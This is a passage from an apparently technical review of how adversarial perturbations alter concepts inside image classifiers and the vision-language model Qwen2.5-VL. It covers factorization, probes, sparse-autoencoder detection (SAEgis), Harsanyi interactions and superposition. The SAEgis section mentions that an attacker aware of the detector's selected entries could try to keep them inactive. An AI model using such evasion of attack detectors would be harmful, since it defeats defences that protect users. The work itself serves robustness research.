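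However, extracting concepts again after an attack can make a concept look new even though the network's concept directions haven't changed. In the earlier factorization example, fur was the direction (2,0,1) and grass was (0,3,0). Take an image with one patch of fur, one of grass and one blank patch, and suppose an attack adds grass to the fur patch, so that its activation becomes (2,3,1). NMF can then return (2,3,1) and (0,3,0) as the two concepts, because they rebuild the attacked image exactly. The saliency map of (2,3,1) covers both the fur and the grass, so it overlaps the old fur map by only 50%. At the 75% threshold, fur counts as changed, even though the attack only made grass, an existing concept, active in one more place.

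One way to avoid this problem is to keep the concept directions from the clean images and fit only new weights for the attacked images, as CRAFT does for new images. In the example, this would correctly give one unit of fur and one of grass. If an attack created a direction that the clean concepts lack, the reconstruction error would rise. Running ICE on two sets of clean photographs would also help, because Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that NMF concepts vary somewhat even between parts of the same data. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the changed concepts are due to the attack.

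Single units don't have this problem, since a unit remains the same before and after an attack. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measured the share of units that match a labelled human concept on clean and attacked images. They compared standard networks with versions that were also trained on FGSM images and penalised for any difference between the activations for a clean image and its attacked copy. The table shows their figures summed over six kinds of concept, from colours to objects.

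| Network | Units matching a concept, clean images | Units matching a concept, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| AlexNet, trained on attacks | 42.2% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16, standard | 62.4% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, trained on attacks | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, trained on attacks | 69.8% | 26.7% |

A unit can stop matching a concept under attack if it starts to respond to attacked pictures of unrelated things. In ResNet-18, training on attacked pictures mainly protected texture units. Under attack, 15.0% of all units in the retrained network still matched a texture, compared with 4.3% in the standard network, but the shares that matched an object were almost equal, at 6.8% and 6.1% respectively. The retrained networks were only slightly robust, with 17% to 28% accuracy under FGSM, so a more robust network might keep more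 of its object units.

### Splitting the perturbation into components

Mikriukov and colleagues also analysed the difference that an attack makes to the activations, which avoids having to match two sets of concepts. If $f_L(x)$ is the activation of layer $L$ for image $x$, the perturbation in activation space is

$$\tilde{\delta} = f_L(x+\delta) - f_L(x)$$

They applied PCA to these differences and counted how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for a given share of the variance. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the possible directions accounted for half of the variance. The lowest figure came from patches on ResNet50 and the highest from BIM and PGD on ResNet18. The table converts the percentages for BIM into approximate numbers of directions.

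| Network | Possible directions in the layer | Needed for half the variance | Needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 44 | 272 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 46 | 272 |
| MobileNet | 960 | 36 | 342 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 59 | 298 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 53 | 487 |

The number of directions needed to explain half the variance in the perturbations is similar in all five networks, and the percentages differ mainly because some layers are wider. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that an attack consists of a few meaningful directions. This seems too strong, since explaining 90% of the variance takes hundreds of directions. Clean activations are usually concentrated in some directions too, so one would expect the perturbations to be uneven anyway.

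PCA can also miss the most important direction, just as it can miss a concept that all the images share. If an attack added exactly (0,3,0) to every patch, that single direction would explain the whole attack, but PCA would miss it because the changes would have zero variance.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did a similar analysis on the pixels of handwritten digits and included an adversarially trained network. They collected FGSM perturbations for many images and looked for directions they shared. Random combinations of the five main directions caused errors on an average of 36% of other images in the standard network, but only 1.7% in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's perturbations were also spread over many more directions. Adversarial training seems to remove directions that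 cause errors on many images. The 1.7% alone would be weak evidence for this, because a robust network resists most perturbations of that size anyway.

### Moving along one component

A direction can account for much of the variance and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Mikriukov and colleagues used NMF to split the perturbations into three concepts. They then moved the clean activation gradually along one of them and passed the result to the rest of the network, $h$:

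$$h\big(f_L(x) + \gamma\,(\tilde{\delta}\cdot m)\,m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tilde{\delta}\cdot m$ is how far the real attack moved the activation in that direction. At $\gamma = 0$ the activation is clean, and at $\gamma = 1$ it has moved as far along $m$ as it did in the attack.

Moving along one or two of the three components usually lowered the network's confidence in the original class and raised its confidence in the target, but more slowly than moving along the whole perturbation. The third component usually supported the original class.

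This experiment is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a count of changed concepts. But a late layer is close to the output, and a large enough step in any direction associated with bananas should make the network predict "banana". Comparing the components with random directions of the same length, and with the direction from the average pickup truck to the average banana, would help show whether the components are special. An attacker also controls only the pixels, and may not be able to move the network's activations along one component alone.

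NMF can't handle negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set every decrease in activation to zero before the factorization. Suppose an attack replaces fur with grass and changes an activation from (2,0,1) to (0,3,0). The perturbation is (−2,3,−1), but NMF receives only (0,3,0). Adding this to the original activation gives (2,3,1), where the fur is still present. The method can therefore show which concepts an attack adds but not which it suppresses. This loss of information may explain why the third component supports the original class. PCA keeps the decreases, and moving along its components had a similar but weaker effect.

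### Directions that belong to the target class

The components from different attacks were similar if the attacks had the same target. In ResNet50, for example, attacks towards "taxi" gave 63 directions, from seven starting classes, three methods and three components each. About 20 directions fell into each of two large clusters, and both clusters contained attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruits. An attack on a picture of an orange thus moves the activations in much the same way as an attack on a fire truck. Mikriukov and colleagues also found at least one large cluster for other targets and networks. The components from patch attacks differed most from those of the other methods.

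A targeted attack has to produce activations that the rest of the network classifies as the target class, so some similarity to that class's usual activations is unsurprising. Untargeted attacks are a better test because they only push the image away from its correct class. Su and colleagues found that these attacks also moved the activations close to the average direction of some wrong class. Earlier, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) had linked the directions that attacks exploit to those the classifier relies on for ordinary images.

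These results fit the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that attacks add genuine features of the target class, but they don't prove it. The shared direction might raise the "taxi" score without corresponding to anything visible in photographs of taxis. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the components only with one another. Comparing them with concepts from clean pictures of taxis would help settle the question.

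They also tested no robust networks, so their results can't show which of these changes adversarial training prevents. Su and colleagues did test such networks. After adversarial training, the average activations for each class were the same for clean and attacked training images, so attacks no longer moved the activations from one class to another. The activations also clustered tightly around these averages, but this isn't necessary for robustness, since networks trained with TRADES, another method that makes networks robust, hardly formed such clusters.

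In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that attacks still cause some harmful changes after adversarial training. They studied the units, or channels, of ResNet-18's last layer before the output. In a standard network, attacks strengthened channels that count against the correct class. Adversarial training largely prevented this, but for one class about 150 of the 512 channels were still much more active on attacked images than on clean images.

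Yan and colleagues then added a mechanism that weakens such channels during both training and inference. It raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack by 4 percentage points, which suggests that the extra activity contributes to wrong answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because rescaling activations can also make gradients less useful to the attacker. These channels do not necessarily correspond to concepts.

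### Reading named concepts

Components from a factorization have no names, so an attack's effects are easier to interpret with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a named concept in a layer's activations. In a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables, an attack that changed the answer for a lemon to "tomato" lowered the "ovaloid" probe's reading in the last layer and raised the "sphere" probe's reading there. The "sphere" reading did not change in the first layer or a middle one. When the attack's target was "banana", the reading for "yellow", a colour that lemons and bananas share, stayed the same in all three layers.

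In these examples, the attack changed concepts that distinguish the target from the original class and left a shared concept unchanged. This is consistent with the target-specific directions. But a few examples aren't enough to establish a general rule, and a probe for "sphere" might be detecting tomatoes by some clue other than their shape.

ConceptLens, the tool introduced in *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gets named concepts from a second network, ALBEF, which was trained on pictures with captions. ConceptLens gives ALBEF the image and a short description, then measures how well the two match, how confidently ALBEF predicts individual words of the description, and which parts of the image go with each word. In CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes that a classifier labelled as birds after an FGSM attack with a budget of 16/255, the reading for "airplane" shifted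 slightly, while the readings for "body" and "sky" shifted much more. Chang and colleagues inferred that the classifier relies heavily on body and sky to recognise airplanes.

This inference is weak because the attacked classifier and ALBEF are separate networks. ConceptLens doesn't use the classifier's activations, so the result shows only how the perturbation changed ALBEF's response to the image.

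ConceptLens can also detect attacks by flagging images whose measurements are unusual. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%, it detected all the FGSM images and 93% of the PGD images at 8/255. It detected fewer images from C&W (66%) and DeepFool (52.5%), which search for very small perturbations. All the attacked images in this test had fooled the classifier, so an attack can succeed without shifting concepts enough for ConceptLens to detect it. ConceptLens can also flag an image whose concepts haven't changed, because the description names the classifier's wrong answer. For example, it can flag an airplane paired with "this is an image of bird" even if the perturbation has no effect on ALBEF.

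### Detecting attacks with a sparse autoencoder

SAEgis, a detector from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), does use the activations of the model it protects. That model is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The attacks change an image so that the model describes something else. An SAE with 32,768 entries first learns to reconstruct the model's activations from 500,000 training examples, without any attacked images. SAEgis then scores each entry on each image:

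$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_{t} a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1 + n_i(x)\big)$$

Here $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activity of entry $i$ at position $t$ in image $x$, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of positions where the entry is active. An entry that peaks at 2 and is active at nine positions scores 2 × log 10, or about 4.6. SAEgis averages each entry's scores separately over 100 attacked and 800 clean images and selects the 256 entries whose average increases most under attack. For a new image, it computes the average number of these entries active per position. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed.

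The table compares SAEgis with two other detectors. One compares raw activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, so it uses no concepts. The other, PIP, uses the model's attention patterns. Each detector combines several layers. Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, and recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flagged. In the tests with new kinds of image, the detector might be trained on everyday photographs and tested on medical images, or the reverse.

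| Detector | Familiar images and attacks (precision / recall) | New kind of image (precision / recall) | New attack (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | 97.7% / 97.0% | 93.1% / 96.2% | 98.6% / 95.8% |
| Raw activations | 97.6% / 98.6% | 71.4% / 99.9% | 99.3% / 96.8% |
| PIP | 97.8% / 92.4% | 96.8% / 70.4% | 97.6% / 83.2% |

SAE entries have a clear advantage on new kinds of image, where the raw-activation detector flags many clean pictures. On new attacks, raw activations work just as well, so detecting an attack does not require extracted concepts. None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector, and an attacker who knew the 256 entries could try to keep them inactive.

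The most reliable sign of an attack may be the texture of the noise, judging by which layers work best for SAEgis. In the tests with new attacks, SAEgis selected its entries using an older method, SSA-CWA, and then had to detect two newer ones. It found 83% to 98% of the attacked images using only the first block of the vision encoder, which responds mostly to textures and edges, but only 28% to 58% using just the layer that passes visual information to the language model. In the classifiers that Mikriukov and colleagues studied, by contrast, most of the change occurred in late layers.

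Attacks seem to work mainly through concepts that the network already has, though they often activate them in unusual combinations or numbers. In SAEgis, the SAE's reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked images. If attacks produced directions that ordinary images never use, the SAE should have reconstructed the attacked images poorly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) replaced the activations of one layer in CLIP with an SAE's reconstruction, and most of the attacked images still fooled the model.

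Even if attacks work through existing concepts, the concepts that change most need not cause the wrong answer. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) found that slight noise can drastically change a network's concept predictions whether or not its class prediction changes. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that deliberately make the two kinds of prediction inconsistent. It attaches linear concept classifiers to a trained network and states rules such as "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". An attack can break this rule by making the concept classifier stop detecting "octagonal" while the network still predicts "stop sign". The network doesn't use the attached classifiers for its answer, so such an attack may fool only those classifiers.

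SAEgis selects its 256 entries because they are more active on attacked images. Some may cause the wrong description, while others may only respond to the noise. To tell them apart, one could switch off the selected entries for attacked images and check whether this corrects the descriptions more often than switching off 256 other entries with similar activity.

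## Concepts defined as interactions between parts of the input

An attack can change a layer's concepts without those changes causing the wrong answer. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University avoids this problem by defining concepts by their effects on the network's output, not as directions in activation space. They cover parts of the input, record how the output changes, and treat the joint effects of several parts as the network's concepts. Any change in the output is then a sum of changes in these concepts.

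### The Harsanyi interaction

Divide an input into $n$ parts, such as image patches or words. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $T$ are visible and a baseline value, often the average over many inputs, replaces the rest. The output is a single number, typically the log odds of the correct class. The Harsanyi interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

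where $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$ and the sum runs over all its subsets, including the empty one. The formula comes from John Harsanyi's work on cooperative games in 1963.

Suppose a bird classifier outputs 0 when nothing is visible, 1 for the eye alone, 1 for the beak alone and 5 for both. The interaction of eye and beak is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Each part contributes 1 by itself, and showing both adds another 3. This extra effect works like a logical AND, because it disappears if either part is covered.

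The order of a Harsanyi interaction is the number of parts in the group, here 2. The output for any partly covered input is exactly the sum of the interactions among its visible parts, as in 5 = 1 + 1 + 3. This is true of any function, even one with random outputs, so the exact match is not evidence that a network has concepts.

Most of the interactions are tiny. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three language models on sentences with ten words as the parts, which allows 1,024 groups. On average, only about 29 to 51 of these groups had an effect greater than 5% of the strongest group's effect. They also proved that this number stays small under three conditions: very large groups have no effect, the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and the average output doesn't collapse when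 parts are covered. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition.

### A second meaning of order

The group's main study of attacks uses a different measure, for pairs of parts. Take two parts $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other visible parts, and write $S_i$, $S_j$ and $S_{ij}$ for that set with $i$, $j$ or both added. Let

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = v(S_{ij}) - v(S_i) - v(S_j) + v(S)$$

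The multi-order pairwise interaction is the average of this difference over all sets $S$ of size $m$:

$$I_{ij}^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[\Delta v(i,j,S)\big]$$

The order $m$ is now the number of other parts that are visible. To see the difference, suppose the example also has a wing, and the output is 2 for the wing alone, 3 for the wing with either the eye or the beak, and 5 for all three. The pairwise interaction of the eye and beak is 3 at order 0, when the wing is hidden, and 5 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 1 at order 1, when the wing is visible. The order-1 value is the sum of the Harsanyi interaction of the eye and beak, which is 3, and that of all three parts, which is −2.

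$\Delta v(i,j,S)$ is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all groups made up of $i$, $j$ and any number of parts from $S$. A high-order pairwise interaction therefore includes both simple and complex groups, so a result about the order of pairwise interactions need not hold for the order of Harsanyi interactions, or vice versa.

### What attacks change

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of several ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. They attacked the images with PGD at a budget of 32/255 and adjusted the attacks to have about the same effect on the class scores. To save computation, they used image patches instead of pixels and estimated the averages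 from samples.

The attacks mainly reduced high-order pairwise interactions. In the standard ResNet-18, interactions between two patches fell slightly when fewer than half of the other patches were visible, but the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059 when 95% were visible. High-order interactions that supported the attack's target class rose.

High orders count for less in the output, however. When the output is written as a sum of pairwise interactions, each has the weight

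$$\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}$$

so a change at order $0.95n$ matters only about a twentieth as much as the same change at order 0. Even with this weighting, high orders accounted for most of the damage in standard networks. In adversarially trained networks, low and middle orders accounted for more of it. Since the attacks had about the same total effect on both, this comparison shows where the damage occurs, not how easy it is to cause.

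To explain the difference, Ren, Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently a pair of patches affects the correct class:

$$D^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\big|\Delta v(i,j,S)\big|}\right]$$

The outer average is over images and pairs. The ratio is 1 for a pair whose effects in four contexts are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and 0 for a pair whose effects are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at low orders. The researchers concluded that these networks learn more low-order interactions that are specific to one category. They argue that this makes it hard for an attacker to assemble a bicycle from local features that clearly belong to a peacock.

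This explanation is plausible, but $D^{(m)}$ doesn't compare categories, so a pair of patches that consistently supports both "peacock" and "turkey" would also score 1 for each. Ren, Zhang and colleagues also argue that robust networks rely on local shapes rather than an object's global outline. That fits the earlier finding that such networks prefer shape although they have fewer units for whole objects.

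### Reinterpreting other defences

The 2021 study applies the same idea to several defences. One defence detects attacked images by measuring how much the output changes when a single part is covered. This measure includes interactions of the highest pairwise order, which attacks affect most. Earlier work had found that robust networks rely more on the low-rank components of an image, which consist of a few simple patterns of rows and columns. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found that removing high-rank components restores high-order interactions in attacked images. They also used low-order interactions to explain why a second attack, aimed back at the correct label, recovers the original image more easily in robust networks.

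The most direct test concerned cutout, a training method that covers a square of each image. The researchers proved that randomly removing pixels mainly weakens high-order interactions. They then removed pixels from attacked images that a network had misclassified, replacing each with the average of its neighbours. The table shows how many of these images the network then classified correctly.

| Network | Square covering 25% | Random 10% of pixels | Random 30% of pixels |
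|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.12% | 19.62% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92% | 22.46% | 39.18% |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.32% | 27.16% | 56.35% |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65% | 24.65% | 45.74% |

These results don't establish that high-order interactions are the reason. Filling pixels from their neighbours also blurs the perturbation, and each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so a small disturbance could undo it. Blurring the images by a similar amount would be a useful control.

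### Noise, transfer and Bayesian networks

Two studies from 2023 used Harsanyi interactions. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and two networks for tabular data. They checked whether each salient interaction, meaning one more than 5% as strong as the strongest, kept its sign under attack. Higher-order interactions changed sign more often. When they added random noise to the input instead, the variance of the interactions grew roughly exponentially with order.

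High-order interactions also generalized less well to new data. The average effects of low-order interactions were similar on training and test images, while those of high-order interactions differed more. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions. In a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network to detect a single AND of several inputs. The network learned an AND of a few inputs directly, but for an AND of many inputs it first learned a mixture of interactions between fewer inputs and only later removed them.

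Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied networks whose weights are probability distributions. Such a network draws several sets of weights and averages the answers. The researchers showed that random weights have nearly the same effect on later layers as random noise in the input and early layers, and then derived what noise does to an interaction. In the simplest case, the variance is

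$$\mathrm{Var}[I(S)] = U^2\Big(\big(1+(\sigma/\tau)^2\big)^{|S|} - 1\Big)$$

where $U$ is the interaction's average effect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\tau$ is the distance between an input value and its baseline.

They argued that interactions this sensitive to noise are hard to learn. High-order interactions were weaker in Bayesian networks than in standard ones on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. The suggestion that this makes Bayesian networks harder to attack relies on the 2021 study.

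The formula predicts much slower growth than the word "exponential" suggests. If the noise is a tenth of the distance to the baseline, the standard deviation is 10% of the effect for a single part and about 32% for a group of ten. Over this range, the variance grows almost in proportion to the number of parts.

### Whether high orders are fragile by definition

A much faster increase follows from the definition of the Harsanyi interaction. $I(S)$ adds and subtracts $2^{|S|}$ outputs, one for each subset. If every output contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variances add up whatever the signs:

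$$\mathrm{Var}[I(S)] = 2^{|S|}\sigma^2$$

An interaction among ten parts has 1,024 times the variance of a single output, so its standard deviation is 32 times as large. If the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.2 for the eye–beak interaction, whose value is 3, and 3.2 for an interaction among ten parts. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the same calculation as an example of when interactions stop being sparse, and suggest removing small noise from the outputs before computing interactions.

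High-order Harsanyi interactions would therefore look fragile in any network whose outputs vary irregularly. This probably explains part of the 2023 results. Both studies averaged the variance over all groups of a given size, most of which have almost no effect. The formula with $U^2$ predicts almost no variance for such groups, but irregular outputs make their variance grow exponentially with group size. The sign test used only salient interactions, but it applied the same threshold to every order, so high-order interactions, which combine more outputs, could change sign more easily.

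The result for Bayesian networks has a similar problem. The researchers averaged the outputs of ten sampled networks, which smooths out irregularities that differ between samples. Averaging would weaken high-order interactions even if each sampled network had as many of them as a standard network.

But an attack's effects, unlike independent noise, take a form that depends on the network. Suppose an attack lowers the contributions of the eye and the beak by 0.5 each whenever they are visible. The four outputs become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 4, and the interaction is still 3. Now suppose the attack works only when both are visible and lowers that output from 5 to 1. The interaction falls from 3 to −1. Changes in high-order interactions can thus show that a perturbation's effect depends on many parts being visible together. To distinguish this dependence from amplified noise, one could compare attacks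 with random perturbations that change the outputs by the same amount.

The calculation doesn't explain the 2021 result, because $\Delta v$ combines four outputs at every order. Averaging over contexts reduces noise most at middle orders, which have the most possible contexts. Noise would therefore affect very low and very high orders about equally, whereas the attacks mainly affected the high ones.

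A more likely explanation is that higher-order interactions are measured with more of the perturbation visible. At order 0, only two patches are visible and the baseline covers the rest of the perturbation. At order $0.95n$, nearly all of it is visible. Ren, Zhang and colleagues make essentially this argument when they explain why high orders are more sensitive. Low-order interactions may therefore seem robust only because the perturbation was mostly hidden, or because the attacker designed it for the complete image rather than a mostly covered one. One could test this by attacking images in which most patches are already covered.

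Exposure is the same for standard and adversarially trained networks, so it can't explain the differences between them. Those differences are the stronger part of the 2021 study.

### Training networks to use particular orders

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) changed the interactions more directly, during training. They isolated pairwise interactions within a range of orders by comparing a network's outputs when different numbers of input parts were visible. One added loss rewards the network for classifying correctly from those interactions alone, and another penalizes it for being confident based on them. The researchers then used PGD to attack networks with five or eight layers trained on two tabular datasets. The table gives accuracy under attack.

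| Training | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High orders suppressed | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Ordinary | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Middle orders encouraged | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| Low orders suppressed | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

This is the best evidence that interaction order affects robustness, but suppressing high-order interactions improved robustness by only 3 to 5 percentage points. On the two-class Census task, even the best network was less accurate under attack than random guessing. The added losses also change how the network treats partly covered inputs and how confident it is, either of which could affect robustness. Deng and colleagues trained image classifiers with these losses but tested robustness only on tabular data. Running AutoAttack on the image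 classifiers would show whether the gain extends to the usual benchmarks.

Most other recent work from the group concerns generalization. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of an image collection. An interaction counted as generalizable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. Generalizable interactions accounted for over 70% of the total effect at Harsanyi order 1, but only 32.75% at order 6. High-order interactions weakened early in training and strengthened again as the network began to overfit. *Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that interactions learned late are more complex and generalize less well.

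Amplified noise could again explain some of this, since two networks with the same concepts but different irregularities would agree less at high orders. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found that the distribution of generalizable interactions across orders decays, while that of the others is spindle-shaped, widest at the middle orders. Pure noise would produce a similar spindle, because ten parts form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one and one group of ten.

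### The choice of baseline

All these measures depend on what replaces a covered part. If a grey patch over the beak looked like feathers, the output for the eye alone might be 2 instead of 1, and the eye–beak interaction would fall from 3 to 2. Partly covered images are also unlike ordinary training data, so a network's outputs for them may be erratic.

The group's 2021 paper, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, proposes choosing the baseline that leaves the fewest salient interactions, since a truly absent part should have no effects. This rule is reasonable, but it weakens sparsity as evidence because the method selects the baseline that gives the sparsest result. A finding about attacks would be more convincing if it held for several baselines.

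### The cost of exact calculation

An exact calculation requires an output for every subset of parts. Ten parts require 1,024 outputs, and the 25 blocks of a 5 by 5 grid would require more than 33 million. Zhang, Ren and Lou therefore measure interactions among only the ten most active blocks and leave the other 15 visible. Sampling makes it feasible to measure pairwise interactions among more parts, as in the 2021 study.

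Grouping pixels into blocks also changes the meaning of order. A complicated texture inside one block has order 1, while a plain blue sky across eight blocks can have order 8. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that order can similarly differ from human ideas of complexity, since a large ball involves more pixels than a small one but is no harder for a person to recognize. High order therefore partly reflects size, so the claim that attacks target complex concepts needs to be checked with grids of different sizes.

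### Whether interactions deserve to be called concepts

Two members of the group, Li and Zhang (2023), asked in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* whether interactions are really concepts or just a mathematical transformation of the output. They reasoned that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs and networks, and consistently support or oppose a class. In their tests, each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of those found in a category. Between 50% and 95% of the salient interactions in one network were also salient in another, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen groups.

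These properties weakened when Li and Zhang added wrong labels or noisy inputs. When every bird was blue and every background red, the networks relied much less on interactions between patches. A purely mathematical artefact would be unlikely to depend on the training data in this way, so the results support describing interactions as learned patterns.

The evidence that interactions recur across inputs applies mainly to inputs whose parts have fixed meanings, such as the front wheel of a motorbike or a square on a tic-tac-toe board. In ordinary photographs, patches 3 and 7 might show an eye and a beak in one picture and two bits of sky in the next. An interaction between them isn't a recurring pattern unless someone first matches the patches by content.

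The decomposition isn't unique either. Suppose a network outputs 1 if any of ten patches shows blue sky and 0 otherwise. This rule becomes 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, each equal to 1 or −1. The group's newer method adds OR interactions, which describe the rule with a single term, and searches for the sparsest mixture of AND and OR. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) defends the AND version by listing the axioms it satisfies, such as that the interactions add up to the output. But satisfying these axioms doesn't prove that a network computes with ANDs. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR interactions are only one possible way to represent what a network has learned.

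## Overlapping concept directions as a source of vulnerability

Interactions describe how a network's output depends on groups of input parts, but not how its layers represent concepts. Another mathematical account explains adversarial examples using the angles between concepts, which it treats as directions in activation space. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of these directions must overlap. An attacker can then change the reading of one concept by altering inputs that belong to others.

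### More concepts than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do pack concepts this way, and called it superposition. One network had to compress five concepts into two hidden units and then rebuild them. When the concepts were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each concept was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

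Suppose the activation $h$ is a sum of concept directions $v_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its concept. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of concept $j$ gives the reading

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the concept's true strength. The second is interference, the false signal from other active concepts whose directions overlap with $v_j$. In the pentagon, $v_j^\top v_i$ is 0.31 for each direction's two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If only concept 2 is active, with strength 1, the reading for concept 1 is still 0.31.

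A network can filter this out by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, but a true strength of 1 then reads as 0.69. The filter fails when both neighbours of concept 1 are active, because together they raise its reading to 0.62. Superposition therefore works only for sparse concepts, which are rarely active at the same time.

A space with many dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than a plane does. Their number grows exponentially with the dimension, so a wide layer can represent far more concepts than it has units, with little interference on ordinary inputs. Some overlap is still unavoidable in common classifiers. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions before its output and distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its class directions can't all be perpendicular.

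Superposition is easy to confuse with units that respond to several unrelated things. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a rotation can produce such units even when all the concept directions are perpendicular.

### What overlap gives an attacker

Suppose that each of five inputs sets the strength of one concept in the pentagon, and that an attacker may change the inputs by a perturbation $\delta$ of length 1. The reading of concept 1 then changes by

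$$\delta_1 + 0.31\,\delta_2 - 0.81\,\delta_3 - 0.81\,\delta_4 + 0.31\,\delta_5$$

The attacker does best by changing each input in proportion to its coefficient, which moves the reading by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$$

With five perpendicular directions, the most the attacker could achieve is 1, by spending the whole budget on the first input.

Comparing 1.58 with 1 understates the problem. An attacker who doesn't change the first input can still move the reading of concept 1 by $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, while with perpendicular directions the reading wouldn't move at all. Overlap therefore lets a perturbation create evidence for a concept without changing anything that belongs to it. If the budget limits each input separately, as $\ell_\infty$ budgets do, changing every input by 1 moves the reading by 3.24 instead of 1.

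For $n$ directions spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the largest shift for a perturbation of length 1 is $\sqrt{n/d}$. With ten concepts per dimension, it would be about 3.2. Many small changes add up to this shift, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier. Superposition also gives a reason for a classifier to respond to inputs unrelated to the class.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by calculating attacks on their small networks, limiting the size of each perturbation to a tenth of the average input's length. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

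### Changing superposition and robustness in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis repeated this test with ordinary gradient attacks and added the reverse test. Their networks compress 100 concepts into 20 hidden units and rebuild them. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a concept is active from 0.1 to 1, because rarer concepts lead to more superposition. They measured superposition as

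$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, $m$. The direction of a stored concept has a length of about 1, so the result is roughly the number of concepts per dimension.

Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated with Elhage and colleagues' method. The one exception was a clear drop in vulnerability when the concept directions formed opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as their number.

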